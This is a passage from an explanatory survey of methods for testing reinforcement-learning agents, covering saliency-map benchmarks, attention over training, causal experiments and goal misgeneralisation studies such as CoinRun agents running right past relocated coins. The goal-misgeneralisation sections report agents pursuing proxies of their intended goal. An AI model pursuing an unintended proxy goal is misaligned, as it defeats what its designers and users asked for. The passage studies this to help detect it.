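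Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on DQN agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout:

- **Occlusion Sensitivity** covers one square patch at a time with a plain colour and measures the change in the predicted return of the chosen action.
- **Noise Sensitivity** is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
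- **RISE** covers many random parts of the image at once. A pixel is salient if the prediction tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- **LIME** divides the image into irregular regions, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.
- **SARFA** measures the effect on the probability of the chosen action, and also takes into account how the probabilities of the other actions change.

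In their first test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and made a new map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so the maps should change a great deal if the method reflects the trained network.

Most of the methods passed. Noise Sensitivity was the main exception, because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious fault, since the output layer turns the network's internal features into values for the actions. The cause was evidently the method's formula, which adds up changes across all the actions. When the researchers changed it to measure only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer, whereas replacing the blur with black patches made hardly any difference. LIME also had a suspicious result on one of three similarity measures,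 but this was probably because it draws the same region boundaries for a given image regardless of the weights.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights. To test whether the highlighted pixels matter to the agent's output, Huber and colleagues started with an image of black or random pixels. They then uncovered the real pixels 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with the most salient. If the map is accurate, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly, so the area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered should be large. They did not remove salient pixels from an intact image because perturbation maps are made in much the same way, so the test would have favoured them.

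DQN's output for an action combines how good the situation is in general with the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the alternatives. The researchers used the total predicted return to represent the value of the situation, and measured the advantage separately to represent the choice of action. The table gives the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man over 1,000 game states. Higher is better, and figures are comparable only within a column.

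| Method | Return, black background | Advantage, black background | Return, random background | Advantage, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Randomly generated map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

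On a black background, Occlusion Sensitivity was best at finding the pixels that determine the predicted return, and SARFA was best at finding those that determine the choice of action. On a random background, both did worse than a map of random numbers because of the colour used to make the maps. Replacing the black patches with grey ones raised Occlusion Sensitivity's area for predicted return from 0.54 to 2.98 on the random background, but lowered its results on the black background to about the level of a random map. SARFA's results reversed in a similar way.

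RISE had the most even results across the four tests, although it was well behind the best method in the two black-background tests. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, randomly generated maps beat all five methods in the random-background test of finding the pixels behind the choice of action. Results also varied greatly between game states.

A tester therefore has to decide what the map should explain before choosing a method. For example, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the score display, while the other methods regularly did. The score helps a network predict how many points are still to come, so a map may highlight the display because of that prediction rather than the choice of action. In Amidar, it took an experiment to show that the display affected the agent's play.

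Comparisons like this are uncommon. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning agents compared their method with another explanation method, and that 55 included a user study.

### Saliency over the course of training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured how saliency shifts between objects as an agent learns, whereas most researchers have mapped a few frames from a trained agent. Beylier's team also tried to answer Atrey and colleagues' criticisms by replacing visual impressions with numbers and checking those numbers against the agent's behaviour.

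Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two inputs contributed to it in the ratio 2 to 1, the first input receives 4 and the second receives 2. The total stays the same at every layer. The researchers then add the relevance of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average the result over 50 images. They call an object's share its "attention", although the networks have no attention module. Because they calculate the shares on the same 50 images throughout training, any change must come from the network's weights.

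In Breakout, the researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. At first, the share of saliency on the bricks and the score display fell in all the agents, while the share on the ball and paddle rose. This happened before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, the agents' development differed by algorithm. The table gives approximate results, and its last column shows the effect of changing the colour of the bricks.

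| Algorithm | Share on the bricks | Final score | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 60% | 200 | Lost nearly all its score |
| QR-DQN | 60% | 400 | Lost nearly all its score |
| A2C | 20% | 400 | Little change |
| PPO | 20% | 400 | Little change |

QR-DQN, a relative of DQN, scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so its weakness did not show in the scores. As a control, the researchers changed the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together covered a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

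The four algorithms differ in many ways, any of which could have made two of them fragile. A further experiment narrowed down the cause for DQN, which, unlike A2C and PPO, keeps a store of past experience and trains on it repeatedly. The researchers varied the size of this store from 100 steps to a million, with three agents at each size. With larger stores, the bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% to 60%, and the agents became more sensitive to the bricks' colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

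A second set of experiments used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward. In another, the agent also earned points for hitting the second ball and lost them for missing it. Trained agents then faced 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. They mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. Agents trained with an unrewarded second ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes hit it, a habit their scores wouldn't have revealed.

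The claim about overfitting in the third set is less well supported. A simulated human arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agent received camera images and signals about the position and movement of its joints. Agents trained with fixed buttons had saliency mostly on the joint signals, and Beylier and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned something like muscle memory. Agents trained with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres had more saliency on the buttons. But the researchers don't report testing the first group with moved buttons, which would have shown directly whether those agents depended on fixed positions. The two groups also differed greatly in skill, with an average score of 76.4 for fixed buttons and −4.5 for moving ones.

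Beylier and colleagues repeated their main Atari and Pong analyses with three other saliency methods and found broadly the same patterns, though the shares differed. When they repeated the button comparison in the arm task with gradient maps, the difference went in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

The brick experiment improves considerably on interpreting single frames because it specified a feature, changed it, included a control and measured the effect on behaviour in several agents. But it doesn't establish what the agents were using the bricks for. Bricks are a legitimate part of Breakout, so a 60% share doesn't prove that the agents relied on a shortcut. They may have failed simply because the new colour was unfamiliar, as with the recoloured Atari games in an earlier section.

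A high share may partly reflect an object's size. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, its share was higher even before training. Comparing different agents on the same images avoids much of this problem. The method also depends on a list of objects chosen in advance, so it is poorly suited to studying relationships such as the distance between a player and an enemy, and would have been little help with the hypothesis about Amidar's enemies.

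Beylier and colleagues suggest that these measurements could one day predict how well agents generalise, but they haven't yet tested this on held-out levels. Their evidence so far is that saliency can help identify which change to a familiar game will cause trouble.

### From a map to an experiment

The Amidar score display can illustrate how to combine a map with an intervention.

1. **Make the maps and check them.** The tester makes maps of many frames, using at least two methods, and includes one that measures the chosen action. Maps of the same network with random weights should look different. If the score display is bright in most of the frames, it is worth investigating.

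2. **Write down a hypothesis that includes behaviour.** For example: "The score is salient because the agent has learned to use it as a bookmark, resulting in the same turns whenever it reaches the same score." An alternative is that the network uses the score only to predict future reward. The second hypothesis would explain the same map.

3. **State what each hypothesis predicts in an altered game.** Suppose the tester leaves the player and enemies where they are but changes the displayed score from 100 to 150. An agent that uses the score as a bookmark should tend to make the turn it normally makes at 150. An agent that uses it only to predict reward should make its usual turn. An agent that is merely confused by the mismatch may play badly, but it has no particular reason to choose the turn that belongs to 150. The tester should also decide in advance how large a difference would count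 as support.

4. **Run the altered game and record what the agent does.** The actions matter more here than a new map, since in Amidar the maps hardly changed when the agent's play did. The tester should repeat the experiment from many positions and with several independently trained agents, and should make an equally large change to something the maps did not highlight. If both changes cause the same number of wrong turns, the agent is probably sensitive to any unfamiliar image.

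A tester can check a dark region in the same way. If the maps are dark where the enemies are, the tester can move an enemy into the player's path and see whether the agent turns away.

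## Did the agent learn the intended goal or something that accompanied it?

An agent can keep its skills in a new environment and still fail because it pursues the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It can happen when two things always occurred together in training, such as a coin and the end of the level, and the agent learned to pursue the one its designers didn't intend. A low score can result from either this or a lack of skill. To tell which, testers have to separate the two things in the test environment, record where the agent goes, and work out how often it would reach the intended goal by accident.

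### Two ways to fail

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent showed a capability failure when the researchers turned its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. It showed goal misgeneralisation when they brought in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner skilfully past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though its observations included its past rewards. It scored much lower than it would have by acting at random.

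The return often gives no such hint. Here are two invented agents, each tested in 100 levels where the coin is in an unusual place:

| Agent | Collected the coin | Reached the end without it | Died or got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 55 | 42 | 3 |
| E | 55 | 3 | 42 |

Agents D and E have the same average return. E needs more practice at jumping, but that practice would only help D reach the end more reliably. A tester therefore needs to record where each episode ended, whether the agent passed close to the coin, and whether it died or got stuck.

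Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They count it as capable if a little further training would be enough. If the coin is on a ledge that the agent can't reach, running past it is no evidence about the agent's goal.

### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the far right of every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 such levels, then tested them in levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Only the coin had ever earned a reward during training, so the reward function was not at fault.

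Training on 100,000 different levels hadn't prevented this, because the coin was at the end of every one. When Langosco and colleagues trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often. Larger percentages reduced these failures further. In a replication with a different learning algorithm, Shah and colleagues found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level even when the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth.

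The first experiment shows that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but not what it was pursuing. It might have been moving right, seeking the wall at the end, or returning to the coin's usual position. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses this agent as its example of goal misgeneralisation, describes it as going to the coin's original location, but "keep moving right" fits the wall experiment better.

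PPO also trains a second output, the critic, to estimate future reward. In a comparison of 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the permeable-wall episodes, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent continued through it. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, so a tester couldn't have identified the policy's goal from the critic's estimates.

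### The coin-blind baseline

An agent that runs through a level from left to right will hit many coins by accident. To interpret its success rate, a tester needs to know how often an agent that ignored the coin would collect it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing a standard agent in 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's improvement over this baseline was only 8% of the improvement needed for a perfect score, so its 59.13% is weak evidence that it had learned the intended goal.

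If the baseline also ran in 50,000 levels, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, so the remaining difference of 3.63 points is too large to be chance. It still isn't evidence that the agent sought the coin, because the trained agent could avoid monsters and lava and so survived to run into more coins. In one episode, it jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

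A better baseline makes the coin invisible but still collectable, which leaves the agent's skill unchanged. When Shah and colleagues tried this, their standard agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had been collecting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed visible coins less often than that, even when no training level had a randomly placed coin, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. The success rates in these studies aren't directly comparable, because the baselines and scoring differ.

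### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. In one, they trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained several agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A little variety in training therefore helped much less here than in CoinRun.

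In a second maze game, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between matching colour and matching shape. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line first). Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim was to collect yellow things, the agent generalised correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it.

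Agents do not always prefer colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black diamonds in small mazes. They then tested each agent with all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with new colours and shapes. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on another, and features of the first object often remained attractive after the second stage, even if the second object lacked them. An agent's goal can therefore depend on its whole training history. Brown and Young ran each training sequence only once and used the same kind of network for all the agents.

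An agent may also pursue something that was useful only as a means to reward. In the game Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in the corner of the screen.

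A tester can sometimes expose the problem by running longer episodes, without moving anything. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields that could destroy the monsters chasing them. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained in long episodes. Training in 100-step episodes fixed this.

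### A formal definition

To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues ask whether pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path better than a fixed mechanism does. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible reward functions R and give each a weight w(R) for how plausible it is in advance.
2. For each R, calculate the probability of the path τ if an agent were pursuing R with occasional mistakes. The weighted average is p_agent(τ) = Σ_R w(R) p(τ | R).
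3. Do the same for a list of "devices" d, which are fixed rules for turning observations into moves. This gives p_device(τ) = Σ_d w(d) p(τ | d).
4. Compare the two. If the return in the new environment is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average, the policy has undergone goal misgeneralisation.

For example, suppose a mouse in a 400-square maze takes the only direct route to a corner, which is ten steps long. If an agent seeking the corner makes each correct move with probability 0.9, it takes this path with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. With 400 equally plausible goals, the corner contributes 0.35/400, or about 0.0009, to p_agent. If the only device on the list picks one of four moves at random, p_device is 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.000001. Pursuing a goal therefore explains the path about 900 times better, even after spreading the weight over 400 goals. Comparing the products w(R) p(τ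 | R) also shows which goals are most likely.

The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths generated by simple rules. Smaller numbers in the middle two columns mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
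| Wanders until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes the wandering policy from the other three. It gives the second and fourth policies the same probability of pursuing a goal, but the second policy's low return shows that it is pursuing the wrong one.

The tester can list every square on a grid as a possible goal, but can't list every possible goal in a game seen through thousands of pixels, where the reward might depend on any combination of objects and events. The most faithful way to calculate p(τ | R) would be to train agents on each candidate reward and see how often they took the path, but this would take far too much computing. The answer also depends on which devices the tester lists. In practice, researchers compare a few plausible goals by experiment, as with the permeable wall.

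### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They found that the mouse had learned something more complicated than going to the corner.

They studied about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region. Each had a "decision square", where the route to the cheese separated from the route to the corner. The mazes had no loops, so a mouse that went directly to the corner would never reach the cheese. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so predicting that it would go directly to the corner would have been wrong in most of them.

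A statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. The mouse was therefore more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, perhaps just behind a wall, than to cheese the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line.

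Mini and colleagues next looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 channels, high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, though they evidently carried some other information.

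Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. The edit didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. The researchers also recorded how the presence of cheese changed the network's internal values. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

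These results show that the network had learned to locate the cheese and to use its location in some situations. The 11 channels could simply mark where the cheese is, with later layers determining whether the mouse goes there, so the results don't show that the channels encode a goal of reaching the cheese.

The CoinRun agent may not even have had such a map. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain which action to take. It asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and asking at random times worked better, so an agent's own uncertainty can't be relied on to reveal a mistaken goal. The researchers also trained two helper policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was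 visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and it tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably didn't represent the coin at all. However, ledges might just have been a good enough cue for the second helper.

### Training on the levels that matter

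An agent can learn to tell the intended goal from its substitute if the two lead to different places in a few training levels. But if the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner still succeeds in the other 99%, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing levels by regret:

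regret(π, level) = best possible expected return in the level − expected return of π in the level

With a reward of 1 for the cheese and no discounting, the corner-seeker's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when the cheese is somewhere else that the agent doesn't pass. Levels of the second kind are rare, so its average regret is only 0.01. A method that searches for high-regret levels will keep returning to them, because the agent earns nothing there until it learns to seek the cheese.

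Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the levels that distinguish the goals make up at most a share ε of training, some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can come within ε of the best average return. By contrast, they prove that if a policy can observe which level it is in and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return will be within ε of the best possible under any mixture of the same levels.

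They tested this in three maze games, varying the proportion of separating levels. Ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels to avoid goal misgeneralisation in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest version combined ACCEL, the level-editing method described earlier, with exact regret calculated by a maze-solving program. It worked in all three games at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to 0.001%.

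Usually no such program is available, so the tester has to estimate the best possible return from the highest one seen so far. This estimate was poor in Keys and Chests because agents seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way to produce those levels. When the training mix had no separating levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some.

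Armstrong and colleagues developed ACE, a method that doesn't use rewards from the new levels. It collects unlabelled images from 50 test levels and produces two reward functions that both fit the training data. A person picks the right one by comparing two pictures, and the agent then trains on it for 100,000 steps in the test environment. The agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that used the average of the two rewards instead of a human choice reached 65.42%. Both figures are well above the 55.50% baseline, but this wasn't a zero-shot test, because the agents trained further in the new environment. The method belongs to the lead author's company, which hasn't published the algorithm, so other researchers can't readily check it.

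Another approach is to use a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree to cross a small grid with lava. Reading the tree suggested that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. The paper presents this as detecting goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure, unless the agent stopped where the goal used to be.

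### Is a "goal" only a description that fits?

A sceptic can object that these experiments show only behaviour, and that any behaviour fits some goal. Even an agent that repeats a fixed list of moves could be said to have the goal of making those moves. If so, attributing the CoinRun agent's failure to a mistaken goal adds nothing to saying that it ran to the right.

Shah and colleagues accept part of this. Their definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal or desire it. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that describing a system in terms of goals is justified when it helps predict what the system will do.

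MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. For a proposed goal, they find the model of a more or less competent goal-seeker that best predicts the agent's actions, and compare it with random guessing:

score = average log-probability the model gives the agent's actions − average log-probability under random guessing

Suppose cheese is to the left or right of a mouse, which moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model scores −0.50 and random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always moved towards the cheese and 0 for one that moved at random. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum goal-directedness if the proposed goal can refer to the agent's own actions. They avoid this by considering only goals about chosen features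 of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the result depends on which features the tester thinks to include. Their experiments used only a 4-by-10 grid, and the computation may be impractical for larger problems.

A high score in the training environment can't show which of two goals an agent learned if the goals coincide there. But a goal inferred from some tests can predict the results of others. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give every object a score for each agent, then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Their predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The training hadn't required this consistency, since no agent had earned a reward for choosing between two goals.

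They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They fitted it only to agents trained on one object, but it could predict the choices of agents trained on two objects in succession, with a smaller error than the alternative models they tried. The model therefore does more than restate what each agent had done.

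## When does success in many environments show a general strategy?

Success in many environments is good evidence of a general strategy only if an agent with a narrower strategy would probably have failed in some of them. The CoinRun agents in the previous section had trained on 100,000 levels, but an agent that dodged obstacles and kept moving right would have solved those levels too. The number of environments therefore matters less than whether the strategies a tester is considering would produce different results in them. Some theorems establish how wide a range of goals or changes would guarantee that a successful agent's policy contains a model of its environment, but existing test suites fall well short of the theorems' conditions.

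### Many rules fit the same results

A policy assigns an action to every situation. A test shows the agent's actions only in the situations that come up, so it cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in other situations. If 20 situations remain untested and each offers two actions, 2²⁰ policies, or about a million, fit the results. This is called underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine a single explanation.

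Most of those million policies are bizarre, and a tester can reasonably give them little weight in advance. The serious rivals are other simple rules. Bayes' theorem shows how much a result should change the odds between two of them:

new odds = old odds × P(result | rule 1) / P(result | rule 2)

If the coin is always at the end of the level, "go to the coin" and "go right" would both take the agent there. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so success on a thousand more levels of the same kind would not change the odds between the two strategies.

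### Separating three rules

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and the tester records whether it goes left or right. In training, the coin and the wall that marks the end of the level were both on the right. The tester considers three rules:

| Level | Coin | End wall | "Go right" | "Go to the coin" | "Go to the wall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
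| Test 1 | Left | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| Test 2 | Left | Left | Right | Left | Left |

Test 1 separates the coin rule from the other two, and test 2 separates "go right" from the other two, so each rule has its own pattern of results across the two tests. If each level has only two outcomes, at least two levels are needed, because one level can divide the three rules into only two groups. A single level with three exits could separate all three rules, such as one with an open corridor to the right, the wall to the left and the coin up a ladder.

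Real agents make mistakes, so the tester needs to repeat the test. If an agent turns the way its rule predicts 90% of the time, one left turn in test 1 multiplies the odds of the coin rule over either rival by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Three left turns in three versions of the level multiply the odds by 729 if the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because an agent that turns left whenever the right-hand side looks unfamiliar would do so every time. The tester should therefore vary the scenery and include mirror images of the levels.

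Even then, the tests have eliminated only two of three candidate rules. An agent following the third, "Go to the coin if it is nearby, and otherwise go right", would pass both tests if the coin was always close. This rule is plausible because the maze-solving mouse in the previous section was more likely to go to cheese that was nearby. Ruling it out would take another level with the coin far away on the left.

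### Two agents that look alike

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, developed a systematic way to run such tests. They write the agent and its environment as a single program:

w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω)

o_t = O(w_t, ω)

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω)

a_t = A(m_t, ω)

At step t, w is the state of the world, o is the observation, m is the agent's memory and a is its action. The random seed ω fixes all the randomness, so the tester can rewind an episode to any step, change one thing, and compare what happens next. The tester also builds a much smaller causal model with only the features of interest, and estimates the model's probabilities from many episodes.

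In the pick-up test, a reward lies somewhere in a square room. Agent A trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and agent B trained with it only in the southern quarter. The table shows how often each agent collected the reward in 1,000 episodes per agent with the reward moved.

| Position of the reward | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, in the south | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Moved within the south | 98.8% | 98.6% |
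| Moved to the west | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| Moved to the east | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| Moved to the north | 98.5% | 23.0% |

The ordinary test gives almost no reason to prefer A to B, but A is more than four times as likely to collect a reward in the north. Déletang and colleagues note that B did worse the further the reward was from the south, and infer that it had generalised to some extent. Distance can't fully explain B's results, because they differed between the east and west, which are equally far from the south. Some of B's successes may also have been accidental. Testing an agent that couldn't see the reward would show how often accidental successes occur, as with the invisible coin.

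Another of their tests shows why the tester has to change the environment instead of just sorting results from the ordinary one. In a T-shaped maze, the reward was at the left or right end and the floor was grass or sand. In the ordinary mazes, the type of floor always matched the reward's side. Two agents each went left in 99.6% of the ordinary mazes with the reward on the left. When the researchers set the reward's side independently of the floor, one agent still went to a reward on the left 99.6% of the time, but the other did so only 53.6% of the time.

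The difference comes from which floors each calculation includes. With f for the floor, the two probabilities are

P(left | reward left) = Σ_f P(left | f, reward left) P(f | reward left)

P(left | do(reward left)) = Σ_f P(left | f, reward left) P(f)

The "do" means that the tester put the reward there. In ordinary mazes, a reward on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum includes only that floor. The second sum weights each floor by how often it usually appears. If the floors are equally common, the second agent's 53.6% is the average of going left 99.6% of the time on the matching floor and about 7.6% on the mismatched one, so it was choosing its direction from the floor.

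Sometimes two different strategies succeed in every environment of interest. For example, two agents had to reach a reward behind a door. One had trained with the door sometimes open, and it reached the reward in 97.7% of episodes. The other had trained only with the door closed, and it reached the reward in 99.1%. When the door was already open, the first agent picked up the key about half the time, and the second almost always did. If only the reward matters, the second agent's habit is harmless and its strategy is general over these rooms, but the habit would be a fault if fetching a key were wasteful or dangerous.

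In these tiny grid worlds, a person could easily spot the suspicious feature. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypothesis takes a lot of work and that they don't know how to automate it.

### How training can favour the wrong strategy

A tester can choose levels that distinguish between two strategies, but an agent learns whichever one earns more reward in its training levels. Ghosh and colleagues (see the first section) show that this strategy can do worse than the other on new levels, even when the training and new levels come from the same distribution.

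In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or use a hand-drawn map. Suppose it has learned to read every map in its training zoos but would misread 20% of new ones. The robot learns to rely on the map because it beats the windows by 5 percentage points in training, but in new zoos the map does worse by 15 points. The map always shows where the otters are, but the robot has seen too few maps to read new ones reliably.

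They express this by treating the agent's experience, D, as evidence about which process M it will face. If the prior over possible processes is right, the expected return in the test is

J_test(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

This is an average over all the processes compatible with what the agent experienced. A policy that is best in one process may do very badly on average, and the policy with the best average may take actions that are not the best in any process. Looking through the windows is one such action, because in every zoo somebody who could read the map would do better.

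In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong answer and kept guessing at the same picture until it was right. DQN learned to give one answer per picture, and when that answer was wrong on a new picture, it kept repeating it. Two modified versions performed equally well in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the remaining answers from most to least likely.

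For example, suppose the evidence makes a new picture 60% likely to be a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress. An agent that goes through the answers in that order makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 mistakes on average. An agent that always answers "shirt" has a 40% chance of never finishing. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent with no memory should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or about 47%, 33% and 19%. It then makes about 1.7 mistakes on average.

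LEEP, a training method based on this idea, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. The final policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three Procgen games and about equally well in a fourth. With only 50 training levels in the Maze game, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. The researchers chose the four games because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them, so the results don't show how much the method would help elsewhere.

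Agents with perfect training scores can still respond differently to a mistake. Testers can use levels where an agent's first choice is likely to fail and see whether it then tries something else.

### Success across many goals

The tests so far rule out rival explanations one at a time. Several theorems instead identify conditions under which success guarantees something about the policy, whatever the rival explanations are. The guarantee in the first of these, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state.

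The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal as an extra input, and never chooses its actions at random. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in it is its depth. The agent can meet a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences.

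Suppose that for every composite goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It is then possible to calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or gets closer to the best possible success rate. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points at depth 101 and 2.4 points at depth 1,001.

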